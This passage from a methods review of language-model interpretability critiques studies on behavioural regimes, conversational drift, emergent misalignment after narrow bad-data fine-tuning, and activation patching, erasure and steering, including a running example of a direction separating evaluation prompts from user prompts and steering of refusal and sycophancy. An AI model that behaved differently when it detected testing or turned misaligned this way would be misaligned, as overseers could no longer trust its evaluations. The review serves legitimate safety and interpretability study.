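For the remaining condition, she picks a fixed question and asks it before the trigger appears, while it is present and after it is removed. She asks each time in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question does not affect later turns. If the answer differs from the first one while the trigger is present, that shows only that the model uses its context, but a difference after the trigger is removed is much better evidence of a regime.

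A researcher can strengthen the cue step by step and then weaken it again. A system with two stable states typically switches back at a weaker cue than the one that switched it on, an effect called hysteresis.

### A claim of "functional regimes" in GPT-2

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) applied measures from brain research to GPT-2-medium, a small older model. They ran the model 15 times in each of five conditions, generating 256 tokens per run. In three conditions, the model was intact and answered reasoning prompts, repeated a phrase, or answered the reasoning prompts at a very high temperature. In the other two, it answered the reasoning prompts after they had removed most attention heads from its top four layers or added noise to those layers' weights.

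They reduced each run to one index with two equally weighted parts. One part measures how long fluctuations in the activations persist, and is highest when that persistence is at a level typical of waking brains. The other measures how much the synchrony between coordinates varies over time. Reasoning had the highest average index (0.411) and repetition the lowest (−0.575).

Ugail and Howard give details of four pairwise contrasts, all between reasoning and another condition. Only the contrast with high temperature survived correction for multiple tests. But the printed test statistics do not match the paper's own table of means and standard errors. For reasoning against repetition, the table implies

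$$t = \frac{0.411 - (-0.575)}{\sqrt{0.077^2 + 0.098^2}} = 7.9$$

and the text gives 2.48. The other statistics disagree as well:

| Statistic | Printed | Implied by the means and standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| $t$, reasoning against repetition | 2.48 | 7.9 |
| $t$, reasoning against high temperature | 4.98 | 6.1 |
| $t$, reasoning against removed heads | 1.66 | 2.1 |
| $t$, reasoning against noisy weights | 1.60 | 2.0 |
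| $F$, all five conditions | 3.75 | 22.6 |

The standard errors in four of the five conditions are consistent with the spread of individual runs, which the paper reports separately. The error is therefore probably in the test statistics, and the averages may differ more clearly than the text indicates.

Larger differences would not support the claim either, because the recorded activations came from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, while the damaged layers were 20 to 23. The damage could affect the recorded blocks only indirectly, as Ugail and Howard acknowledge, through the tokens that the model went on to write. The same is true of a change in temperature. The whole difference must therefore come from the text in three of the four contrasts, including the one that remained significant after correction. Ugail and Howard also concede that their conditions combine several factors, such as the variety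 of words and the regularity of the output, and that repeated prompts may have inflated the sample. Fifteen random draws from ten prompts give about eight different prompts on average.

The ordering of conditions was less stable than the paper suggests. In blocks 1 and 4 alone, the model with heads removed scored 0.444 and the intact model scored 0.196.

No run switched conditions, so there was no transition to examine, and one number per run could not have shown a transition. The distributions overlapped, which Ugail and Howard themselves read as "continuous variation rather than discrete state transitions". The conditions are regimes only in the looser sense that Overland and colleagues describe.

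### Drift in conversations

The best evidence for different responses to the same input comes from Lampinen and colleagues, who asked Gemma 3 27B the same yes-or-no questions before and after a conversation in which it claimed spiritual powers. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general science questions. A steering edit that pushed answers towards "yes" in an empty context pushed answers about chakras towards "no" after that conversation.

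The change was easy to undo. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the projections flipped with each change of side. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the projections much of the way back. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model represents whichever role the conversation currently implies. This explanation fits the evidence better than a lasting change of state does.

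Lu and colleagues used a similar design in their experiments with the Assistant Axis. They opened 2,750 conversations with different combinations of a role and a harmless question, then followed each with the same 440 harmful questions. The further the first response lay from the assistant's usual position, the more often the model gave a harmful answer next ($r$ between 0.39 and 0.52). However, the role instruction was still in the context. Distance also did not determine the behaviour, since "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

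The curves for their longer conversations decline gradually, but each curve averages up to 100 conversations, so individual conversations may still switch suddenly. If every conversation dropped abruptly at a random turn between 1 and 10, the average would fall in a straight line. The change-point test therefore has to run on each conversation separately.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, tested persistence directly. They labelled each response for a behaviour, such as refusal, and estimated the probability that the next response would have the same label. Their measure adds the two probabilities of staying put:

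$$\text{Tr}(T) = P(\text{present} \mid \text{present}) + P(\text{absent} \mid \text{absent})$$

If earlier responses have no influence, the sum is 1. It averaged 1.31 over three models and six datasets, and was highest for refusal (1.57 and 1.59) and lowest for false answers (1.12 and 1.13). In a two-state chain of this kind, the influence of a response is multiplied each turn by the sum minus 1. With a sum of 1.31, only 3% of the influence remains after three turns.

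Even this apparent short memory may come from the order of the questions. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and models tend to respond similarly to similar questions. Suppose that a model refuses 90% of questions on one topic and 30% on another, with no influence from earlier turns. If half the questions come from each topic and neighbours share a topic, a refusal follows a refusal with probability 0.75, and a non-refusal follows a non-refusal with probability 0.625, so the sum is 1.375. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the carryover largely disappeared. They conclude that carryover needs a coherent conversation, but shuffling would also remove carryover caused by the similarity of neighbouring questions. Asking the same question after different earlier responses would separate the two explanations.

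### Jumps during fine-tuning

Training data can also trigger abrupt changes in a model. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), warns that a model's behaviour and its internals need not change at the same time or equally suddenly. For example, in three of the four models followed in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), the hidden states reorganised during fine-tuning, but refusals of harmful prompts stayed at a noise floor of 2% to 3%.

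Much of the recent work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This behaviour starts at different times in different runs, so averaging the runs would hide any jump. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the last checkpoint before the behaviour appeared ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40, and two runs of the same model differed by 12 steps.

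*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested for hysteresis by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The safe answers were initially much longer than the risky ones. About 40 safe examples removed the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back, which looked like hysteresis. When the lengths were matched, the second round made the model misaligned again.

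Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the path of the adapter, the small set of weights that the training changed. Edward Turner and colleagues had earlier reported such a turn at the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues found one near step 200 of the first round, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour and did not recur in later rounds. They tracked weights, so their result does not show whether hidden states jumped.

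The choice of measure can also produce a jump. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) trained models to prefer one word over a near-synonym, such as "longing" over "yearning". In SmolLM-360M, a score based on the predicted probabilities jumped by 0.69 in one training step, while the gap between the two words' raw scores rose by only 0.009. They conclude that the discontinuity came from the softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, and that nothing jumped inside the model.

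The softmax can make a smooth change look sudden, but it cannot account for a jump this large. The probability of "longing" reportedly rose from 0.5 to 0.95 in that step, which requires the gap between its raw score and some other word's to change by at least $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$. The measured gap uses word vectors scaled to unit length, so it is not the gap that the softmax receives. The raw scores, and perhaps the hidden states, may have jumped after all.

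Freezing the word vectors eliminated the sharp jumps in SmolLM-360M and GPT-2-medium, but all ten test sentences still showed them in LLaMA-3.2-1B, a result Prakash and Dontabhaktuni cannot explain. Jumps can therefore occur without the word vectors moving, but the hidden states were free to move in every run. A researcher would have to run the change-point test on the hidden states' projections to find out whether they jumped.

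The table compares these studies with the four conditions for a regime change:

| Study | Separate clusters | Abrupt transition | Persists without the trigger | Different response to the same input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ugail and Howard | No, distributions overlap | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Weak, one exchange partly reverses it | Yes |
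| Lu and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Weak, position follows the latest message | Yes, with the role still in context |
| Simhi and colleagues | Not tested, only distance between averages | Not tested | Unclear, neighbouring questions were similar | Not tested |
| Rao and colleagues | Not tested | No consistent jump in the weights | No, once lengths matched | Yes, after retraining |
| Prakash and Dontabhaktuni | Not tested | In the probabilities, unclear in the hidden states | Not tested | Yes, after training on those inputs |

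## Causal tests: patching, erasing and adding a direction

The tests so far only read hidden states, so they cannot show whether the model uses the information found there. A causal test edits a hidden state partway through a forward pass, runs the remaining layers, and measures how the output changes.

### The three edits

**Patching** replaces the hidden state at one site with the hidden state from a donor run:

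$$h \leftarrow h^{\text{donor}}$$

A narrower version replaces only the projection onto a direction $v$ and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone:

$$h \leftarrow h + \left[(h^{\text{donor}} - h)\cdot v\right]v$$

**Erasure** removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

**Steering** adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

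With $v = (0.6,\,0.8)$ and $h = (2,\,1)$ as before, the projection is 2.0. Erasure gives $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, whose projection is 0. If the donor state is $(1,\,3)$, with a projection of 3.0, replacing the projection of $h$ with the donor's gives $(2.6,\,1.8)$. Steering with $\alpha = 4$ gives $(4.4,\,4.2)$, whose projection is 6.0. The three edits use the same unit vector but move the hidden state by distances of 2, 1 and 4.

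| Edit | Edit size | What a change in output supports |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | $\lVert h^{\text{donor}} - h \rVert$ | Something in the donor's state is sufficient to change the output |
| Replacing the projection | $\lvert (h^{\text{donor}} - h)\cdot v \rvert$ | The donor's value along $v$ is sufficient |
| Erasure | $\lvert h \cdot v \rvert$ | The normal output needs the part along $v$ |
| Steering | $\lvert \alpha \rvert$ | A push of this size is sufficient |

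Findings of necessity or sufficiency from these tests apply only to the site, kind of prompt and size of edit tested, with the rest of the network left as it was.

Erasure also removes more than people usually intend. In the invented example, the average projection is 3.1 for evaluation prompts and 2.5 for user prompts, a gap of 0.6. Setting the projection to zero in an evaluation prompt moves the hidden state about five times that far, to a value typical of neither kind of prompt. If the output changes, the model may only be reacting to the loss of a component that both kinds of prompt share. To test her claim, the researcher should replace the projection in each evaluation prompt with the projection from its matched user prompt.

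### Site, outcome and strength

Each of these choices lets a researcher try options until one succeeds. The site should come from a rule that ignores the outcome of the edit, as in Eftekharizadeh's experiment, or from a sweep on separate data. Wang (2026) used separate data in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*. The prompts redefined a word, for instance by stating that "small" means "big", and then asked for a synonym of "small". The word's usual meaning made models favour "tiny". Wang patched in hidden states from a prompt that redefined a neutral word, at three positions: the redefined word, its new meaning and the later question. For each of 200 random splits per model, Wang chose the site on one part of the items and measured the three-position patch's advantage over the best two-position patch on the rest. The advantage was positive in 83% to 100% of splits, depending on the model.

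The outcome measure needs to be fine enough to register a small effect. Eftekharizadeh first planned to rely on the text of the model's explanations, but a small edit rarely changes which word comes first in the ranking. In Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 edited runs gave a score of exactly zero. That is a limit of the measurement and not evidence that the edit does nothing. The difference between the log-probabilities of two answers, called a margin, moves even when the text stays the same. Dividing by the effect of changing the prompt itself puts it on a readable scale:

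$$E = \frac{\text{mean}(M_{\text{edited}} - M_{\text{base}})}{\text{mean}(M_{\text{donor}} - M_{\text{base}})}$$

where $M_{\text{base}}$ is the margin in the unedited run and $M_{\text{donor}}$ the margin in the donor run. The averages belong inside the fraction. Suppose that an edit moves the margin by 0.4 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, where the full changes are 4.0 and 0.1. The ratio of averages is 0.15, but the average of the two ratios is 1.05, because the second prompt has almost no effect to divide by.

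A margin combines two scores, and both are worth checking. In Wang's experiment, the score for the old meaning, "tiny", fell at least as far with donors that failed to restore the margin as with donors that restored it. The score for the new meaning distinguished the two groups, because it collapsed only with the wrong donors. Reporting only that the edit suppressed the old meaning would have counted failures as successes.

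Unlike patching and erasure, steering has a strength to tune, and raising $\alpha$ until the output changes is a search for an effect. The researcher should fix $\alpha$ on separate data and report it as a multiple of the natural gap. For example, she would report $\alpha = 3$ as five times her natural gap of 0.6. She also needs a run at $\alpha = 0$. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes one because the original responses came from a different serving system, which could have changed the text by itself. Its decoding always picks the most likely token, so sampling noise cannot explain a difference either.

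### A control for each edit

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The run's own hidden state as donor | The editing code changes the output |
| A donor from unrelated text, or a vector of zeros | Any disruption at this site has the effect |
| A donor from another prompt with the same label | The donor's topic or wording has the effect |
| A donor with neutral text of equal length | The donor's token positions do not line up |
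| A sham donor, with an impossible value of the property | Any odd statement in the donor's text has the effect |
| A shuffled-label direction | The fitting procedure yields influential directions whatever the labels |
| A covariance-matched direction | Any direction of typical variation has the effect |
| The same direction with its sign reversed | Pushing either way has the same effect |

Researchers can easily forget to test a donor prompt with the same label as the recipient. If a researcher patches a user prompt's hidden state into an evaluation prompt and the output changes, she should also patch in the hidden state from a second evaluation prompt. If that changes the output just as much, the difference in label did not cause the change.

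Wang's study lacks a control of this kind. Patching all three positions restored 92% to 106% of the lost margin in five small models. When the hidden state for the new meaning came from another item, recovery fell in all 142 cases. But the other items mostly had different target words, so the matching state may have helped only because it carried the word "big", rather than the link between "small" and "big". Wang acknowledges that separating these explanations would require donors that share the target word.

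Controls should also move the hidden state as far as the real edit does, and using unit vectors does not ensure this. Erasing a direction with a projection of 3.1 moves the hidden state by 3.1, while erasing a random one might move it by only 0.1. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, matched the random controls to the size of the real edit for every prompt and layer. For erasure, the matched control has to shift the hidden state by the same distance along the control direction, because scaling up the control's own erasure would remove more than the projection and reverse its sign. Researchers who do not rescale their controls should at least report the sizes of the edits.

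### Splitting a patching effect in two

Any foreign hidden state may disturb the run it enters. To find the part that depends on the donor's content, patch in two donors that differ only in the property. Suppose that the prompt has value $X$ and the alternative is $X'$, and measure movement towards the output for $X'$. Call the effect $\Delta_X$ for a donor that carries $X$ and $\Delta_{X'}$ for one that carries $X'$. Then

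$$G = \frac{\Delta_{X'} + \Delta_X}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_X}{2}$$

$G$ is the generic part, which both donors produce, and $C$ is the part that depends on what the donor carried.

Eftekharizadeh needed this split to catch an error. On 40 development questions, patching hidden states from the model's answering run into its explaining run moved the prediction by 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of changing the hint. Patching from a donor with the other hint moved it by 0.189. $G$ is therefore 0.19 and $C$ is −0.0025, so the whole effect was generic. The cause was misaligned tokens. The procedure matched them by index, so it patched states from the hint's words onto words of the question.

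The corrected version replaced the hint with neutral text of the same length, saying that an expert "did not conclude what the answer is". $C$ was −0.0009, with a 95% interval of −0.020 to +0.011, and $G$ was also close to zero. A sham donor, in which the expert recommended an option that did not exist, gave a $G$ of −0.053 with an interval that excluded zero, while its $C$ was +0.001. If the sham had been the only comparison, the effect of a strange sentence could have been mistaken for transport of the hint.

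### Eftekharizadeh's main experiment

The main experiment used directions. Each question came with the hint "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. The hint raised the rate of choosing X by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 65 in Qwen3-8B and 64 in Llama-3.2-3B. Only 1.8% of the later explanations from Qwen3-1.7B mentioned the expert, as did 6.4% from Qwen3-8B and 0.4% from Llama-3.2-3B. The hint therefore affected the answer, but it was unclear whether it also affected the computation behind the explanation.

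The prompt for the explanation fixed the answer at X and ended "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Eftekharizadeh edited the hidden state at the last token of the original question, either erasing the hint direction or replacing the state's projection onto it with the value from a run with a different hint, and measured the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the edits with shuffled-label and covariance-matched directions, using three random draws of each.

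To compare them, let $\theta$ be the effect of the real direction and $\theta_0$ the effect of a null direction on the same questions. The specificity ratio is

$$R = \frac{\lvert \theta_0 \rvert}{\lvert \theta \rvert}$$

Passing required the upper end of the 95% interval for $R$ to be below 0.50, so that a direction with no information about the hint reproduced less than half the real effect. The interval for the real effect also had to exclude zero, since a ratio with a denominator near zero is meaningless. A third condition required the null direction's effect to be within 0.10 of zero. This threshold was too loose to matter here, because the largest effect of the hint direction in the study was 0.0028.

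| Model | $R^2$ for recovering the hint | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.0000 | −0.0002 | No measurable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.0000 | +0.0001 | Detectable on replacing, but tiny |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | +0.0028 | 0.0000 | Shuffled labels reproduce most of it |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | −0.0006 | +0.0005 | Passes on replacing, with unequal edits |

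In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the hint had an effect whose interval (+0.0022 to +0.0035) excluded zero. A covariance-matched direction had a smaller effect in all three draws, even though its edits were nearly twice as large. However, a shuffled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Its edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real ones, so larger edits do not explain its effect.

The effect may still be partly specific to the real direction. The real and shuffled directions differed in effect by about 0.001, and the interval for that difference excluded zero in two of three draws. Shuffled directions can also lie close to the real one, as Luo and colleagues found for sycophancy, and would then be expected to share its effect. The other edit weakens the claim further. Replacing the projection changes only what differs between hints, and it had no measurable effect in this model.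 Erasure also removes whatever all the prompts have in common along that direction, which would explain why a shuffled direction worked almost as well.

Only Llama-3.2-1B passed, and its erasure effect had reversed between the selection and test splits. Replacing the projection moved the prediction by 0.00047 (interval 0.00020 to 0.00075), and the ratios were 0.16 to 0.23 for shuffled labels and 0.01 to 0.04 for covariance-matched directions. However, the edit along the real direction moved the hidden state about three times as far as the edit along the shuffled-label direction and twelve times as far as the edit along the covariance-matched one. The design makes this imbalance likely, because the real direction is fitted to the difference between hints, and the edit's size is that difference measured along the direction.

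The shuffled direction produced 16% to 23% of the effect with about 37% of the edit size. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, which is plausible for edits this small, an edit of equal size would have produced roughly 40% to 65% of the effect, and the result would probably have failed. Eftekharizadeh still counted the result as a pass because the rules were fixed in advance, and published the edit sizes beside it. The second limit is that changing the hint also changed whether the hint agreed with the fixed answer.

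Before turning to directions, Eftekharizadeh patched single components, such as attention heads, and ranked them by effect. With a differently worded hint, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the hint's effect on the model's answers, 2.85 times as much as random sets from the same layers. For the model's explanations, the same kind of ranking gave a ratio of 2.42 on one set of questions, above the required 2, but only 1.85 on another. Changing the outcome measure from one position to the whole sequence reduced the ratio for answers from 2.85 to 1.28, even though the components behind the answer had not changed.

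### Patching results that survive their controls

Some causal claims have much stronger support, and the best of them predict a specific new output. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where a model stores the rhyme it will need at the end of the next line. The first line of a prompt might end with "fright", which calls for a rhyme such as "night". They patched in the hidden state from a run in which that line ended with "fear", and counted how often the second line now rhymed with "fear". General damage to the hidden state is unlikely to produce that rhyme.

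Patching Gemma-3-27B at the last word of the line switched the rhyme in up to 96% of samples for this pair of words, and patching Qwen3-32B there switched it in up to 90%. Patching in a vector of zeros or a donor from a sentence about the weather had almost no effect. An early patch at the last word comes close to replacing the word itself, so its success is not surprising.

Probes could decode the coming rhyme from the line break after the last word in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, but only Gemma used the information there. Patching the line break had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. In Gemma-3-27B, it switched the rhyme in 63% of samples at layer 33 (95% interval 48% to 78%). Influence over the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30.

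Ma and Rui ran the zero-vector and weather controls at the last word, not at the line break, so these controls support the Gemma result less directly than they might seem to. Two other checks add some support. Patching random sets of attention heads at the line break left the rhyme unchanged, and steering with average differences between rhymes showed the same shift at around layer 30. The interval for the patching rates is wide because they come from only five pairs of prompts.

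Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, built the control into their choice of word pairs. They split words that Llama2-7B normally treats as one token, such as "poor", into two pieces and measured how well the model put them back together. They scored this by the cosine similarity between the hidden states for the split word and the intact word near the end of the network. The model reassembled "po" + "or" well (0.91) and "err" + "or" badly (0.48). They then patched the output of the layer-1 attention heads (counting from zero) at the second piece from the successful run into the failed one. The patch closed 53% of the gap between the failed run's similarity to "poor" and the successful run's.

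If attention carries information about the first piece, the attention patch should have no effect when both words start with the same piece, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". It closed 1% of the gap in those pairs, while patching the output of the layer-1 MLP closed 53%, which suggests that the MLP combines the incoming information with the second piece. Ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" provided another control. On a measure adapted to both cases, the attention patch closed 6.2% of the gap for phrases and 50.8% for split words.

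The main outcome is a similarity between hidden states, so it needs a link to behaviour. Busigin and Pinter found that the 20% of split words with the highest similarity to their intact versions led to the same next-token prediction 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest 20%. The method doesn't work for words that are always split, because they have no intact version to compare with.

The strongest test of use checks whether the model computes with the edited value. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, fine-tuned a model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then flipped one bit of the state in the model's activations while leaving the written text alone. A model that uses the edited value should apply the next move to it. In the two versions of the task, the model's next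 state agreed with the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. When the donor state came from a run whose own continuation pointed to a different answer, the model still followed the current move in 80% of cases in the first version, so the edit had supplied a state rather than a ready-made answer. Getting such a clear result required a toy task whose rule the researchers knew and a model they had trained to write down its state.

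### Dormant pathways

An edit can change the output through a route the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that patching along a direction can make a model behave as if a feature had changed when the edit has instead activated a "dormant parallel pathway".

Two coordinates are enough to show how. Let the first be 1 when a prompt has the property and 0 otherwise, and suppose that later layers ignore it. Let the second be 0 on every normal prompt, and suppose that the output equals it. Prompts with the property then have the state $(1,\,0)$, the others have $(0,\,0)$, and the output is always 0. Now patch the projection onto $v = (1,\,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the first kind of prompt into the second:

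$$(0,\,0) + \left[(1,\,0)\cdot v\right]v = (0.5,\,0.5)$$

The output rises to 0.5. The projection tracks the property and the edit changes the output, but the property has no influence on the output at this site. The projection differs between prompts because of the first coordinate, while the edit changes the output through the second, which is normally inactive.

A difference in means would give $(1,\,0)$ here, and patching along it would correctly have no effect. A search for the largest patching effect would instead find the tilted direction. The danger is therefore greatest when researchers optimise a direction to change the output, which is another reason to build a direction without reference to the outcome.

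Replacing the whole hidden state is a useful check. In the example, it gives $(1,\,0)$ and leaves the output at 0, so editing along one direction changes the output more than a full replacement does. This is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because a full replacement can also bring in conflicting information that cancels a real effect.

Almost any direction fitted to real data, even a correct one, will have some component that later layers do not use, so this alone is no reason to reject a direction. The part they do use should vary with the property on normal prompts. Makelov and colleagues conclude only that patching needs additional evidence, not that it is unfit for interpretability. The researcher could estimate which part of her direction affects the output, check that evaluation and user prompts differ along that part, and repeat the patch with that part alone.

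### Redundancy

A causal test that edits too few components can also miss a real cause, because other components make up for the edited ones. When Ma and Rui patched attention heads at the line break one at a time, no head had a measurable effect, and patching the top three together did almost nothing. Patching five switched the rhyme in 46% of samples, and a stricter version that let through only information from the last word switched it in 57%.

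Busigin and Pinter measured the same thing in longer words, where the middle pieces pass on information from the first. Corrupting all the middle pieces of a five-piece word at once did 1.6 times as much damage as the sum of corrupting each alone. The factor was 1.4 for four-piece words. When only one piece is corrupted, the intact ones partly compensate for it.

If erasing the "being tested" direction at layer 20 changes nothing, later layers may have recovered the information from the prompt through attention. To check, the researcher can erase the direction at several layers and at every token. The control then needs to edit just as many sites, because editing more sites is more likely to disrupt the model, whatever the direction.

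### States the model never normally produces

Steering can succeed by pushing a hidden state somewhere no prompt would take it. Shih and colleagues tested this with function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made a Qwen model change present-tense verbs to the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The test prompts contained scrambled examples, such as "dog" paired with the Spanish word for "cat", while the donor prompts contained correct ones. For comparison, the researchers replaced the last token's hidden state with the donor's at the chosen layer and every later one.

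| Edit at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| The donor's hidden state | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Random direction, same length as the function vector | 0.18 | Between −0.32 and 0.09 |
| Other structured directions, same length | 0.61 to 0.67 | Between −0.32 and 0.09 |

The numbers are shares of the reference effect. At their usual strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between scrambled and correct prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they had almost no effect, and the donor's own hidden state had almost none either. Steering therefore did not work by recreating the state that the model reaches at this layer when it performs the task. The experiment edited only the last token,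 so the task information may still be at other tokens or build up over several layers.

In Llama, only the right vector worked. In Qwen, three controls (the vector for another task and two directions built from the differences between prompts) worked at least as well as the right one. A comparison with random directions alone (0.18 against 0.54) would have made the Qwen vector look specific to its task.

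For the researcher's direction, $\alpha = 30$ would be 50 times the natural gap of 0.6. A steering result at that strength could show that she has found a way to control the model, which may be valuable, but it would be weak evidence about what happens when the projection moves by 0.6.

### Steering that follows the answer format

Even a specific, moderate edit can act on the wrong thing. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built directions from questions about whether a behaviour in a given setting is taboo, normal or expected, with those labels always on options A, B and C. A direction that favours "expected" might represent the judgement, or it might just favour the letter C. They froze the directions, moved the labels to different letters and steered again. The table gives the average change in margin over four models, after subtracting the effect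 of random directions of equal length:

| Labels on A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

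Because the design is crossed, averaging each column over all six arrangements separates the effect of the letter from the effect of the meaning. The letter accounts for about 3.6 and the meaning for about 1.0, which together match the original 4.63. A researcher who tested only the original arrangement would have attributed the whole 4.63 to the meaning.

Random directions of equal length could not have exposed this, because the direction did differ from random ones, but in its effect on the option letters. A component chosen because it affects the letters' scores had 15.4% of the direction's squared length and kept 96.3% of the letter effect. The letter effect almost vanished when Gao and colleagues built the direction from hidden states at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared.

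The pattern varied by dataset and model. On a second dataset, about whether actions are good or bad, steering followed the meaning in all five rearrangements. On a third, about whether one sentence follows from another, steering followed the letter in three of the four models and the meaning in Qwen. Shih and colleagues found a related problem when they relabeled a task's outputs. The unedited models adopted the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them.

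A direction for "correct answers" can have a similar flaw. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a fixed vector built to favour correct answers in a Gemma model raised the correct answer when it was already the more likely one, but raised the wrong answer when that was more likely. The vector may have amplified whichever answer was ahead. A test using only questions that the model usually gets right would not have revealed this problem.

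Multiple-choice results may not carry over to open-ended answers either. Gao and colleagues repeated a published steering experiment on two Llama-2 models. The refusal direction strongly raised the score of the refusing option but did not increase refusals in open-ended answers (−0.13 on the judges' scale, interval −0.54 to +0.18). The sycophancy direction lowered the score of the sycophantic option but made open-ended answers more sycophantic. If the researcher's outcome is a choice between "A: refuse" and "B: comply", she should swap the letters on half the prompts and include both requests the model would normally refuse and requests it would normally accept. She should also collect open-ended answers and have them rated by judges who don't know which runs she edited.

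## A published claim checked step by step

*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) makes two claims about language models that describe their own workings. The first is that a direction in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 marks "self-referential processing", in which the model examines itself instead of describing something else. The second is that the model's words track its activations while it does this. Runs with more words like "loop" have hidden states that change less from one token to the next, and Dadfar finds no such relation when the model writes about roller coasters.

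*When Models Examine Themselves* is a good paper to audit because Dadfar tested several rival explanations, reported null results and published the data and code. Dadfar also toned down the wording. An earlier version, dated 9 February 2026, claimed a "circuit", which would require identifying the components responsible, while the later version claims only a direction.

### The experiment and the author's own controls

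Dadfar asked models "What are you?" and had them answer with a long numbered list of observations, called "pulls", about their own processing. Dadfar used a neutral prompt that left open whether the model had inner experience and a "deflationary" prompt that denied it.

The first 145 runs used three closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Under the neutral prompt, every run ended on a word such as "wondering" or "presence". Under the deflationary prompt, 91% ended on a mechanical word such as "process". Ten further sessions with a prompt for pulls about a forest at dawn produced no introspective vocabulary. Closed models do not expose their activations, so the remaining experiments used Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen 2.5-32B.

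Dadfar built the direction by comparing hidden states at the word "glint" in self-examination with those in ordinary description. On 40 new prompts, projections onto the direction separated introspective prompts from others with a $d$ of 4.27 (95% interval 3.08 to 6.51).

For the claim about words, Dadfar ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 50 times without steering. Each run gave a count for each group of related words and several measurements of the hidden states at layer 5:

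- **Autocorrelation:** how similar the hidden states of successive tokens are.
- **Maximum norm:** the length of the longest hidden state.
- **Norm variability:** the standard deviation of those lengths.
- **Spectral power:** how strongly the activations fluctuate at a given frequency.

Dadfar treated each run as one observation, which avoids counting tokens as independent. Dadfar used 25 descriptive texts per word group to test whether the same words tracked the same measurements outside self-examination, and ten common words, including "the" and "pull", to test whether common words would show the same correlations. "Surge" also correlated with maximum norm in the descriptive texts, so Dadfar reclassified that result as general. A correlation for "resonance" fell from 0.45 to −0.04 after Dadfar divided spectral power by the number of tokens, and Dadfar reported it as a null result.

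The measurements use the whole hidden state, not its projection onto the "glint" direction, so evidence for the direction does not support the claim that words track activations, or vice versa.

### Length, repetition and format

Longer runs contain more words of every kind, and Dadfar's word counts are totals per run. If length also affects autocorrelation, the "loop" count will correlate with it even without any direct link. A partial correlation estimates how strongly two quantities $x$ and $y$ would correlate among runs with the same value of a third, $z$:

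$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Dadfar chose not to correct the introspective counts for length, arguing that deeper self-examination produces longer text. This is a reasonable concern, but length has other causes, such as how soon a run starts repeating itself. Dadfar is also inconsistent, because the steering experiments use the density of introspective words instead of totals, and the descriptive "surge" analysis controls for length.

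Dadfar also points out that the descriptive texts showed no correlation, even though they were longer and contained about nine times as many "loop" words. But a correlation depends on how much length varies between runs, not on the average length. If all 25 texts had 1,500 tokens, length could not produce a correlation.

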